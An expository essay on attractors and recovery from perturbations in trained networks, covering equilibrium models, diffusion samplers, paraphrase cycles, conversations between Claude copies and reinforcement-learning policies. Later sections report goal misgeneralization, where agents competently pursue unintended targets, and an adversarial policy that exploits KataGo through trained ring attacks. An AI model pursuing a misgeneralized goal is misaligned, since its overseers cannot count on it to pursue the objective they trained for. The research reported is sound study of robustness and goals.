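new x = x − (step size / 2) × (gradient of the energy at x) + √(step size) × (random noise)

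The formula resembles the training rule, but here x is the image and the weights don't change. Du and Mordatch generated images with this kind of noisy descent in 2019.

As in training, the noise widens each target without stopping runs from reaching it. If the energy has two valleys, the noise will eventually carry the state from one to the other, though a high barrier makes this extremely rare. Hopfield anticipated this in 1982, writing that noise turns stable points into small regions and makes their stability "not absolute". An observer who chooses a single valley as the target has to specify how long the state should stay there. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) cites work that also interprets diffusion models, another kind of image generator, as associative memories.

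*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) applies the idea to transformers. The network takes a context and a candidate prediction and outputs an energy that measures how badly they fit together. Gradient descent then improves the prediction while the weights stay fixed. According to the paper, energy-based models have been hard to scale, and no large general-purpose one was publicly known. The paper adds training techniques that make the energy smoother and closer to convex, which should widen the basins.

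These models are designed to descend an energy, but that does not show that they recover from disturbances. A model that takes only a few steps may stop far from a minimum, in which case a disturbance near the end would still affect the final output. The direct test would be to overwrite the prediction halfway through and compare the final output with that of an undisturbed run.

### Equilibrium models

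A network can also settle without an energy. Bai and co-authors introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. Such a model computes an internal state z* that one further application of its rule f would leave unchanged:

z* = f(x, z*)

where x is the input. The simplest way to find z* is to apply f repeatedly.

Under the rule f(x, z) = (z + x)/2 with x = 1, a state z that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on its way to 1. If the state is then overwritten with 9, it moves to 5, 3 and 2, still heading for 1. The rule z + 1 never corrects an overwritten state, which stays the same distance from where it would otherwise have been.

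The first rule works because it halves the distance between any two states at each step. Any rule that shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor has exactly one end state for each input, and every starting state leads to it. Most equilibrium models don't enforce this property, so they can have several end states or none.

Bai and co-authors trained the network using a formula for the gradient that depends only on the final state, so the program doesn't have to store the steps that led there. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of f until the final state for each training input gives the right answer.

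### Independence from the starting state

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained networks of this kind end up in the same state from different starting states, a property they call path independence. In one task, networks trained on 32-bit strings learned to compute whether the number of ones up to each position was odd or even. In another, they learned to find the route through 9-by-9 mazes. The tests included longer strings and larger mazes, which need more steps.

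To score path independence, Anil and colleagues first run the network on two inputs, such as mazes A and B. They then run it on A again, starting from the final state for B, and on B again, starting from the final state for A. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new final states, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Because the score ignores differences in length, it could miss some cases where the network settles in a different state.

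They also used an optimizer to search for starting states that would lead the network somewhere else, with no limit on how unusual those states could be. The table gives the results for 13-by-13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from hostile start | Accuracy from hostile start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
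| Strings, path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Strings, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

This is strong evidence that some frozen networks meet Flint's definition. A deliberate search found no start from which the path-independent networks fail to reach a small target, although such a start may still exist. The evidence also covers disturbances during a run, because z is the complete state when a program only repeats f on a fixed input. It may not apply to some faster methods for finding z*, which also use a record of earlier steps.

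Across many trained networks, higher path-independence scores went with higher accuracy when the networks ran for many steps. Path-independent networks improved with extra steps, while path-dependent ones got worse when they ran for longer than in training. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks on the string task. Starting half of the training examples from random states and varying the number of steps each raised both the score and the accuracy. Adding a penalty for ending in the same place lowered both. These interventions could have affected accuracy in other ways, but the fact that all three changed the score and the accuracy in the same direction supports a causal link.

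A network can be path independent even if its state never stops moving. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states, and a different method of finding z* led it to a different cycle. Its accuracy was 99.98% with one method and 99.97% with the other. Flint's definition allows for cycles, since a target set can contain every state in a cycle.

Path independence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because a network could reach the same wrong state from every start. But in the string experiments, answers were much more likely to be correct when different starts led to the same end state. A user could therefore check an answer without knowing the solution by running the network again from another start.

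### How training places the second target

When gradient descent trains an equilibrium model, one optimizing system sets the targets of another. The trained weights determine where the network's activity settles and how wide the basins of attraction are, so changing a weight after training may move the targets.

Setting a network's attractors doesn't always require gradient descent. The Hebbian rule sets a Hopfield network's attractors in a single calculation, which doesn't converge on the weights gradually or correct errors in them. Training can also create a target state that the network's activity never reaches during training. Anil and colleagues trained some networks with only five steps per example, too few for the activity to settle, and these networks did poorly even on familiar problem sizes. When the same networks ran for many more steps after training, they converged and answered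 perfectly.

An equilibrium model is also easier to retarget than a Hopfield network. Changing one unit of a Hopfield network's only stored pattern means reversing the sign of every weight attached to that unit, or 999 weights in a network of 1,000 units. An equilibrium model can keep the same weights because each input has its own end state. For example, if the exit of a maze is moved, the same network heads toward a different route.

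*Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of optimization include every system with an attractor, though people usually care about surprising or impressive cases. The rule (z + 1)/2 passes Flint's test as clearly as a maze-solving network does. Robust settling alone doesn't distinguish the two, nor does it show whether either one searches for its answer.

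## Diffusion samplers and repeated generation

An equilibrium model applies one rule to its internal state until the state settles. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, also refines its output repeatedly with frozen weights, but its rule changes from step to step and it stops after a set number of steps. Its configuration space is the set of possible images, and a perturbation is a change to the unfinished image.

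### Removing noise in steps

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) start with a program that fades each training image slightly towards uniform grey and adds a little random noise. The program repeats this 1,000 times, after which less than 1% of the image's original strength remains. A formula gives the result of any number of steps at once, so the program can jump to, say, step 400.

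During training, the program takes a training image, picks a step number at random and adds the matching amount of noise. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and gradient descent trains it to predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction leaves an estimate of the clean image, so the network is called a denoiser. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability given the noisy image.

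To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The denoiser's first estimate is a blur, because almost any image is consistent with pure noise. The program therefore removes only a little of the predicted noise, adds some fresh noise, and runs the denoiser again. It repeats this for 1,000 steps to produce the image.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Trajectory Regularity of ODE-based Diffusion Sampling*, study a version that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the final image. If x is the current image and s the current noise level, the simplest step to a lower level s′ is

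new x = (s′/s) × x + (1 − s′/s) × (denoiser's estimate)

Halving the noise level, for example, moves the image halfway to the estimate.

### Two data points

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only +1 and −1. If x is 0.3 at noise level 0.5, then +1 is about 11 times as likely as −1 to lie behind it, and the weighted average is 0.83. In general, the ideal denoiser's estimate is tanh(x/s²). With very small steps, the sampler follows

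dx/ds = (x − tanh(x/s²))/s

as s falls to zero. The table shows a run with large steps, and two copies in which someone overwrites x at noise level 0.5.

| Noise level | x | Estimate | x, overwritten with 0.3 | x, overwritten with −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.19 | | |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.38 | | |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.76 | | |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
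| 0 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The estimate always has the same sign as x, so no step can carry x across zero. After a perturbation during sampling, x still ends at the same data point unless the perturbation pushed it across zero, in which case it ends at the other one. If the target set contains both points, x reaches it from every starting value except zero. If someone overwrites x with 0.3 after the last step, it stays at 0.3.

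The effect of a push depends on its timing. The next table gives the share of runs in which a push of 0.5 towards zero changes the final answer.

| Noise level at the push | Runs that switch |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2% |
| 0.1 | Fewer than one in a million |

At high noise levels, x is usually too far from zero for the push to cross it. At low levels, x is already close to +1 or −1. The push has the most effect near noise level 1, where the number of x values that equal their own estimate changes from one to three. Zero is the only such value above level 1, and two more appear below it, moving towards +1 and −1 as the noise falls. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) describes work by Albrychiewicz and co-authors that uses this kind of split to find when sampling in larger models settles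 on one group of data.

### A process with a fixed end

The square-root program doesn't correct an overwrite after it halts either. But it halts only when the slope is nearly zero, so a disturbed run takes extra steps. A diffusion sampler takes the same number of steps regardless of any disturbance, so it has few steps left to correct a late one.

In the two-point example, once x is clearly on one side, its distance from the data point on that side shrinks in proportion to the noise level. Chen and colleagues lower the noise level from 80 to 0.002 in one set of runs. On that schedule, a push of 0.1 at noise level 0.1 would shrink to 0.002 by the end, but the same push at noise level 0.004 would shrink only to 0.05.

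Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023), in *Memory in Plain Sight*, describe diffusion models as associative memories that lack the usual guarantee of stability. A Hopfield network settles because its energy never rises, but a diffusion sampler relies on well-designed schedules for the noise and the step size.

The sampler can still fit Flint's definition if its state includes the step number, much as the state of a training run has to include the learning rate. Each point in the basin is then an image paired with a step number, and the sampler can recover from fewer images near the end. While steps remain, the frozen network and the sampling program form an optimizing system. Once sampling ends, the finished image is no longer part of one, just as Flint's house is not after the crew has gone.

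The sampling program, not the network, imposes the fixed end. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) also analyses a flow whose denoiser does not change with time. In the two-point example with the noise level held at 0.5, such a flow settles at 0.999 or −0.999 and returns to the same value after any push that does not carry it across zero, however late the push comes.

### When a sample commits to a class

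In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analysed the same two data points with a sampler that adds fresh noise. Early on, the sampler pulls x back towards zero, so early noise hardly matters. Around a critical time, zero becomes unstable and small fluctuations grow. After that, the sampler pulls x towards whichever point is nearer. In their set-up, the critical time comes when the noise is about 1.2 times as strong as the remaining signal.

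If early noise hardly matters, a sampler should be able to skip the early steps. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on five image collections by starting from pure noise as usual but running the network as if much of the noise had already been removed. As they skipped more steps, image quality stayed about the same up to a certain point and then fell sharply. The sampler therefore tolerates changes to its schedule, as well as to the image, if they come before the critical time.

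Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, measured when in a run an image's class becomes fixed. They stopped the run partway, copied the unfinished image, and continued the two copies with different random noise. With two possible classes, the class was still undetermined at the time of copying if the copies end in the same class about half the time, and already fixed if they always do. Frankle and co-authors had used the same design on training runs.

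Their theory predicts when this happens from Λ, the variance of the training images along the direction in which they vary most. A sample commits at a noise level of about √Λ, measured on the noise scale of the two-point example. The two points have a variance of 1, which gives a level of 1, as before. Each real training set in the table had two classes, such as pandas and seashores.

| Images | Numbers per image | Λ | Predicted noise level |
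|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 by 16 | 768 | 3.05 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 4.1 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 7.8 |

In all five cases, the share of clones that ended in the same class rose from one half to one around the predicted time. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a similar formula for data made of discrete symbols.

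Cloning is a perturbation test because each copy receives a different random perturbation at every remaining step. It tests recovery of the class rather than of the exact image, since two clones can become different pandas.

### Collapse onto a training image

Later in a run, a sample may also start converging to one training image, which Biroli and colleagues call collapse. With the ideal denoiser for a finite training set, collapse is certain, because the sampler reverses the process that added noise to those images and can only end at one of them. The two-point sampler, for example, produces only +1 and −1.

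For a simple model in which the data form round clusters of width σ, with n training examples of d numbers each, collapse comes at a noise level of

σ / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

With σ = 1 and 3,072 numbers per image, this value is about 11.9 for 50,000 images and 10.5 for a million. Lowering the value to 1 would take about 10^462 images. Real images have far more structure than round clusters, so Biroli and colleagues use a more general criterion based on the entropy of the noisy data.

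They tested that criterion on networks trained with only 200 to 2,000 images, because networks trained on larger sets could not represent the ideal denoiser precisely enough. They recorded when clones began to end at the same training image and when the nearest training image stopped changing during a run. Both times agreed well with the prediction. After collapse, the target set of a run is a single image, and the sampler returns to it despite fresh noise.

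### Diffusion models as associative memories

The estimate tanh(x/s²) is also the update rule of the one-unit modern Hopfield network, with β equal to 1/s². Lowering the noise raises β, so a diffusion run resembles a memory search that becomes more selective as it goes.

Ambrogioni (2023) proved in *In search of dispersed memories* that this holds for any finite set of patterns. As the noise vanishes, the energy that the sampler descends has the same minima as the energy of a modern Hopfield network. He then gave both systems corrupted patterns of ten values each and compared their outputs with each other and with the originals. He used the exact formula for the denoiser to avoid training hundreds of networks. With 30 stored patterns, the two systems' outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, but the Hopfield outputs had a correlation of only 0.81 with the originals, so the two systems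 made almost the same mistakes.

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) studied how trained networks behave as the training set grows. They trained models on 38 sizes of training set, from two images to the full collection, and for each size generated four times as many images as the set contained. They called a generated image memorized if it closely matched a training image, spurious if it matched only other generated images, and generalized if it matched neither. The term "spurious" comes from the name for unintended stable states in Hopfield networks.

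Memorized images dominated when the training set was small, and generalized images dominated when it was large. Spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes. One model was trained on shirts with two sleeves and shirts with no sleeves, and it repeatedly generated the same shirt with one sleeve.

Pham and colleagues also tested perturbations directly by adding noise to a finished image, running the sampler on the result, and finding the largest amount of noise from which the sampler still recovered the original. Memorized images had the largest basins, spurious ones had smaller basins, and generalized ones had almost none. The basin volumes are rough estimates because the calculation treats every basin as a ball.

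A sampler can still correct errors when the basin around a generalized image is tiny. Suppose the training data are points on a circle of radius 1. A model trained on two points learns two separate targets, while a model trained on 1,000 learns something close to the whole circle. If someone pushes a nearly finished sample from the second model out to radius 1.3, the sampler brings it back to the circle, but it does not reverse a shift along the circle. The zero-loss curve of the two-weight network behaves the same way. With enough data, a diffusion model therefore fails Flint's test if the target is one particular image, but can pass if the target is the set of all plausible images.

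### Why trained models produce new images

Since the ideal denoiser can only reproduce its training set, a model that produces new images must have learned something else. According to Biroli and colleagues, practical models avoid collapse because they learn a smoother approximation and train on enough data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes this to implicit regularization from the training dynamics. On this account, a run can stop after the model has become a good denoiser but before it has memorized the training images. The sampler's target set then depends on both the loss and how long gradient descent ran.

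*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) reports that denoisers trained on separate sets of images learn similar functions when the sets are large enough. The sets share no images, so memorization can't explain the similarity. With two such denoisers, the deterministic sampler turns the same starting noise into similar images. The smoother approximation and the target set therefore depend more on the kind of data and the architecture than on the individual training images.

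### Autoencoders fed their own output

A program can run a network repeatedly by feeding its output back in as input, even if the network was not built for this. An autoencoder suits this well because gradient descent trains it to reproduce its input.

A network can reproduce a training example without moving other inputs towards it. Suppose the only training example is the number 1. The rule f(x) = x reproduces it but leaves every other input where it is. The rule (x + 1)/2, from the equilibrium example, also reproduces it and moves every other input towards it. Both have zero training loss, so the loss does not determine whether the example is an attractor. Training a denoiser does distinguish them, because the first rule would leave all the noise in place.

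*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) found that autoencoders with many more weights than they need behave like the second rule. Running them repeatedly on their own output recovers training examples, and the same mechanism can store sequences of examples. The paper proves that a network trained on a single example stores it as an attractor. As with the path-independent networks, evidence that runs starting near an example return to it is also evidence that a run can recover if it is disturbed partway through.

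An autoencoder compresses its input into a short internal code, then reconstructs the input from that code. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) repeatedly decodes and re-encodes these codes, treating each step as an arrow from one code to the next. The arrows map where the network would move any code, and some lead to attractors, which are codes that nearby codes converge to as the process repeats. The paper also reports preliminary signs of such maps in language models.

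### Repeated paraphrases

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had a language model paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output. The outputs tended to fall into stable cycles rather than continue to yield new wordings.

If the model always picks its most probable output and the texts have a maximum length, the process must eventually repeat a text and cycle from then on, because there are only finitely many texts. The more informative findings are how soon a cycle begins and whether many different wordings lead to the same cycle.

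The paper also describes an intervention to break the cycles while preserving the meaning of the text. This shows that the cycles' stability has limits, but the intervention aimed to keep the process from settling, so it did not test recovery. A recovery test would replace one paraphrase in the middle of a cycle, then let the process run undisturbed to see whether it returned to the same cycle.

### Conversations between copies of a model

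Anthropic's system card for its language model Claude Opus 4 describes a recurring end state in conversations between copies of the model, which it calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Passages from the card quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* describe a drift towards consciousness, gratitude and mystical themes, and sometimes towards emojis and "silence". Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. Some conversations ended naturally before the later stages, after the copies had discussed consciousness and thanked each other.

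*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a later experiment with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%), and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). A topic is a broader category than an end state, so the Opus 4 figure does not contradict the system card, but it is low for what the card calls a "remarkably strong" attractor.

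The experimenters varied the wording of the opening instruction, which tests a narrow range of starting states. Language models also usually generate each word partly at random, which introduces many small disturbances into a conversation, as random batches do in a training run. Themes that recur despite these disturbances are somewhat robust.

Recovery from a larger disturbance needs a separate test, because the model's next message depends on the whole conversation so far, and no opening instruction resembles twenty turns of mutual gratitude followed by a question about tax law. An experimenter could test whether the end state is a target in Flint's sense by inserting such a question and letting the copies continue. If they returned to gratitude and silence, the conversation would have recovered. If they were still discussing tax thirty turns later, the earlier convergence would have depended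 on the lack of interruptions.

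## Reinforcement-learning policies acting in their environment

In reinforcement learning, a program lets a network act, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The trained network, or policy, is only a function from observations to actions, and nothing in it needs to converge. But together with its environment it forms a closed loop:

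s(t+1) = f(s(t), policy(s(t)))

Here s(t) is the environment's state at step t, and f is the rule for how the environment responds to an action. The weights stay frozen, so the configuration space is the set of environment states, plus the policy's memory if it has one. A perturbation could be a push or a moved object.

### A corridor with a coin

For example, a policy might be trained in a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right, with a wall at each end. During training, a coin always lies in cell 10, and the policy earns a reward for reaching it. Two simple policies would always reach the coin. "Go right" moves right in every cell, and "go to the coin" moves towards the coin and stops there.

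Suppose a run starts in cell 3, and someone moves the agent back to cell 2 when it gets to cell 6. This would expose a policy that had only memorized "seven moves right, then stop", because it would make its last four moves from cell 2 and end in cell 6. The "go right" and "go to the coin" policies would both still reach cell 10, as they do from every other cell, so telling them apart requires moving the coin.

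| Agent starts in | Coin in | "Go right" ends in | "Go to the coin" ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10, after passing the coin | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The agent and the coin can each be in any of ten cells, which gives 100 states. Training covers only the ten states with the coin in cell 10. The two policies behave identically in those ten and in 36 others, where the coin has moved but is still to the agent's right. They differ in the remaining 54. A test that moves the coin can still miss this difference. If every run starts in cell 1 and the tester records only whether the agent touched the coin, both policies score 100%.

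"Go right" reaches the target "agent in cell 10" and "go to the coin" reaches the target "agent on the coin", each from all 100 states. Each target contains ten states, so the two systems fit Flint's definition equally well, though their targets share only one state. Recovery after a perturbation measures the basin. The revealed target is the target set inferred from where a system goes after perturbations. To identify it, an observer needs perturbations that would lead to different end states depending on which candidate target is the right one.

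### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested networks trained to play simple video games by breaking a regularity that had held throughout training and watching where the agent went. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

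| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end of the level | Coin in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and went to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
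| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The 89% figure excludes runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, only chests earn a reward, and opening each one takes a key. Collecting keys was a good strategy while keys were scarce, but half of the keys in the test were useless.

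In CoinRun, moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin" but left other candidates, including "go right" and "go to the end wall". To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. Training had also produced a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so the policy took the agent past the place where the critic predicted the most reward.

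In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. That rate would be misleading on its own, because a program that only made random rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's small lead comes from avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it. Their company was promoting its own remedy, but the result agrees with that of Langosco and colleagues.

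More varied training changes the goal an agent learns. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

These experiments examine the behavior of the closed loop formed by the policy and its environment, not the computation inside the network that produces it. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and they don't claim to have shown mesa-optimization in their agents. Researchers also dispute whether such a policy should be called an "optimizer".

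### A policy with more than one target

A policy can have different targets in different situations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. Mini's team placed the cheese outside that region in about 5,000 mazes and examined the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner.

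The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time using only three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. A single target of "cheese" or "corner" therefore describes this policy badly, and an observer who tested only a few mazes could have concluded that either was the target.

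Mini and colleagues also tried to retarget the policy by editing its activations. They found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network mark the position of the cheese. Raising just one of the 32,768 activation values at that stage often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze instead of the cheese. By Flint's standard this is only partial retargeting, because the new target was less robust than the old one. The edit worked poorly for places far from the route to the top right corner, and moving the cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels.

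### Pushes, payloads and kicks

Robots face disturbances that no one can list in advance. A basin depends on the whole loop of policy and environment, so the basin of a robot policy trained in simulation can change in the real world, where f is different.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a policy that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation, while randomly varying properties such as friction and gravity. In a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, a policy trained with a fixed range of variation averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for much longer, with a steadily widening range, averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

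In the cube task, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not encountered any of these disturbances in training, but it could still turn faces and flip the cube. If it turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back. The researchers did not measure success rates under these disturbances.

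They did measure success without them. The full test requires 43 successful turns and flips in a row, and the best policy managed it in two of ten trials. A failure rate of a little under 4% per move would produce that result. Dropping the cube ends the trial, so a loop that usually corrects its mistakes can still reach a state it can't recover from at some point in a long task.

Walking robots provide stronger evidence. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot's policy in simulation on rigid ground only. The policy used sensors in the robot's own body and no cameras. The real robots walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, and they completed four 60-minute missions in a competition without the policy failing. A robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load (22.7% of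 its weight), although the simulation had never included such a load. An earlier hand-designed controller could not climb any step with the load.

More recent tests measure the edge of the basin. In *RecoverFormer* (2026), a simulated 35 kg humanoid recovered from every 0.1-second push of up to 100 newtons and from more than 68% of pushes of 250 to 300 newtons. A 300-newton push of that length changes the robot's speed by about 0.9 metres per second. *ADP* (2026) defines the edge as the largest impulse from which a humanoid recovers more than 80% of the time, averaged over four directions. Its best policy reached 115.5 newton-seconds, nearly four times the impulse of the hardest push in *RecoverFormer*, although the two papers define recovery differently.

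A disturbed robot may also settle into a pose other than the intended one. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid started from squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back and stood up in 93.4% of 10,000 trials. In most failures, the robot got stuck in a pose and could not get up in the time allowed. Some of these poses may be unintended attractors, like those of a Hopfield network, or the robot may have needed more time.

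Policies usually get far fewer trials on hardware than in simulation. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) reports that a wheeled, two-legged robot got up in all 15 outdoor trials, and that it also got up and drove on after someone kicked it over. Fifteen straight successes are good evidence of a broad basin of attraction, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

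### Gaps that random tests miss

Random disturbances can also miss a small gap in the basin. If one state in a million leads to failure, 10,000 random trials have a 99% chance of finding no failures. An opponent who searches for such states can find them much more reliably.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. The search is hand-written, unlike the planning that researchers report finding inside some game-playing networks, and the amount of search per move is measured in "visits". KataGo's target is a won game, and its opponent is part of the environment, so changing the opponent changes f. KataGo wins from almost any reasonable position against ordinary opponents.

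Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary used only legal moves to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players, but the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

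KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of the other two, a version of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

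| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
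| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the separately trained attack in the last row took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended version. People see the new rings as small variations on the old ones and find them no harder to defend against.

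The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks, so the original architecture is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and may never come across certain positions. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo impractical to exploit, because the weakness would remain but be hard to find.

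KataGo beat other strong programs and many professional players used it for years before anyone found the rings. A claim that a policy is robust therefore has to state which perturbations the testers tried and how hard they searched. By that standard, Anil and colleagues' search for hostile starting states is better evidence of a broad basin than random starts would have been.

### Scoring goal-directedness

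Observers could use a formula instead of their own judgement to identify a policy's target. Langosco and colleagues tried one such method in a small grid world. The method compares how well an agent's path is predicted by assuming that the agent is heading for some square, and by assuming that it follows a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it. It gave the first explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and 0.07 for an agent that wandered at random unless it stumbled on a memorized route. The researchers had written the rules that generated these paths, so the test shows that the method can work, but not that it works on trained networks.

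MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a more general score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, equally often, that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The calculation has four steps:

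1. For each possible level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here this means moving towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese.
2. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. The probability is 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
3. Average the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
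4. Subtract the same average for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's location predicts their behaviour equally well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same prediction.

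The corridor shows what this score can and can't reveal. Suppose the agent stands in cell 5 and we score only its next move.

| Policy | Where the coin is | Score for "coin" | Score for "right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go right" | Always to the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Go to the coin" | Always to the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Go right" | Left or right, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |
| "Go to the coin" | Left or right, equally often | 0.69 | 0 |

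Both policies get the top score for both goals when the coin is where it was in training. The formula separates them only after someone moves the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour in the situations tested, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit those situations.

They tested the score in a small grid world with a cliff. It fell towards zero as they made a policy's moves more random, and it also fell as they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Flint's requirement that the target be small serves a similar purpose. When a program searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the program could pick out the nearest goal squares, which the policies were heading for.

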